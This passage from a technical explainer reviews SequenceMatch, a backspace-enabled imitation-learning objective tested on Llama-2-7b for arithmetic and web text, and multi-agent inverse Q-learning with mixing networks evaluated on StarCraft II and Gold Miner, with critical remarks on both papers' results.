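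A better divergence cannot help if a wrong token has no sensible continuation. Cundy and Ermon add a backspace action, which deletes the last token. Ordinary text contains no backspaces, so they occasionally insert a random token into the training data, followed by a backspace. They record the correct token as the intended action, as if the environment had randomly replaced it. The model therefore trains in an environment with random errors that don't occur when it generates text. They acknowledge this bias but found that the examples helped. The insertions also make transitions random again, so a single recorded next state no longer gives the exact implied reward.

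Llama-2-7b, an open language model, was fine-tuned on 5,000 addition and subtraction problems in various number bases. On 200 test problems, training with SequenceMatch gave higher accuracy than maximum likelihood or behavioural cloning. The improvement was small when no errors were inserted and the model therefore had no examples of backspacing. Each result is an average of only two training runs.

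Cundy and Ermon also gave the trained model four partial answers with wrong digits. It deleted the initial wrong digits in all four cases. They report three correct final answers, but only two of the four answers they print are correct. For example, the model answered 4417 instead of 4407 for 4354 + 33 in base 8.

In a second experiment, the same model was fine-tuned on web text. The MAUVE score measures how closely the distribution of generated text resembles that of human text, and perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts real text.

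| Training | MAUVE (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 6.99 ± 0.02 |
| Maximum likelihood with backspace | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 7.02 ± 0.02 |
| Unlikelihood training, which penalizes repetition | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 7.10 ± 0.02 |
| SequenceMatch | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 7.13 ± 0.03 |

Adding the backspace to maximum likelihood didn't help, so the improvement probably comes from the new objective or its combination with the backspace. The advantage over unlikelihood training is within the error ranges, which come from two sets of generated samples and don't include variation between training runs.

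### Several agents

When several agents cooperate, a joint action consists of one action per agent. Ten agents with ten actions each have 10^10 joint actions, too many to compute the log-sum-exp exactly. Bui and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each agent i a separate soft Q-function that depends only on what that agent observes and does. Each Q-function gives a value V_i and an implied reward r_i.

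One mixing network combines the values into V_tot, and another combines the negative rewards into a total loss on the expert's data. Training minimizes this loss plus (1−γ) times the average of V_tot over initial states. The objective is convex in the Q-values if both networks are convex and non-decreasing. To ensure this, Bui and colleagues take the absolute values of the networks' weights and use a convex activation function. Additional networks compute the weights from the global state, which is available only during training. After training, each agent acts on its own observations.

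Convexity alone doesn't preserve the correspondence between rewards and Q-functions. For the joint softmax policy to be optimal for the total reward, V_tot must be the log-sum-exp of the joint Q-function. This holds if the joint Q-function is the plain sum of the agents' Q-functions and every agent sees the full state. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the joint log-sum-exp is then the sum of the V_i, and the joint policy is the product of the individual policies.

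Even a weighted sum can break this equality. For one agent with Q-values (1, 0), doubling the soft value gives 2.63, while the log-sum-exp of the doubled Q-values is 2.13. So with a general mixing network, minimizing the objective doesn't solve the joint inverse problem, even though the objective is convex.

The plain sum has a different drawback, which is that without a penalty, the agents learn nothing from each other's data. Bui and colleagues prove that minimizing the unpenalized objective is equivalent to training each agent separately if both networks are the same weighted sum with fixed non-negative weights. A χ² penalty on the total reward makes each agent's training depend on the others, because the square of a sum contains products of different agents' rewards.

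Bui and colleagues compared these approaches on six StarCraft II battle tasks and three levels of Gold Miner, a game in which two teams compete to collect gold. They used up to 4,096 demonstrations per task. The table shows the average of the reported win rates for each game.

| Method | StarCraft II | Gold Miner |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 10% | 21% |
| Separate IQ-Learn for each agent | 19% | 10% |
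| IQ-Learn with summed Q-functions | 29% | 13% |
| Multi-agent GAIL | 23% | 26% |
| Mixing networks | 56% | 35% |
| Expert | 82% | 76% |

The mixing networks won about twice as often as the summed version in StarCraft II and almost three times as often in Gold Miner. They therefore imitated better in these games despite losing the exact correspondence, but win rates don't show whether the implied rewards are meaningful. On three simpler coordination tasks, the mixing networks only slightly outperformed the best alternative on two and did worse than behavioural cloning on the third.
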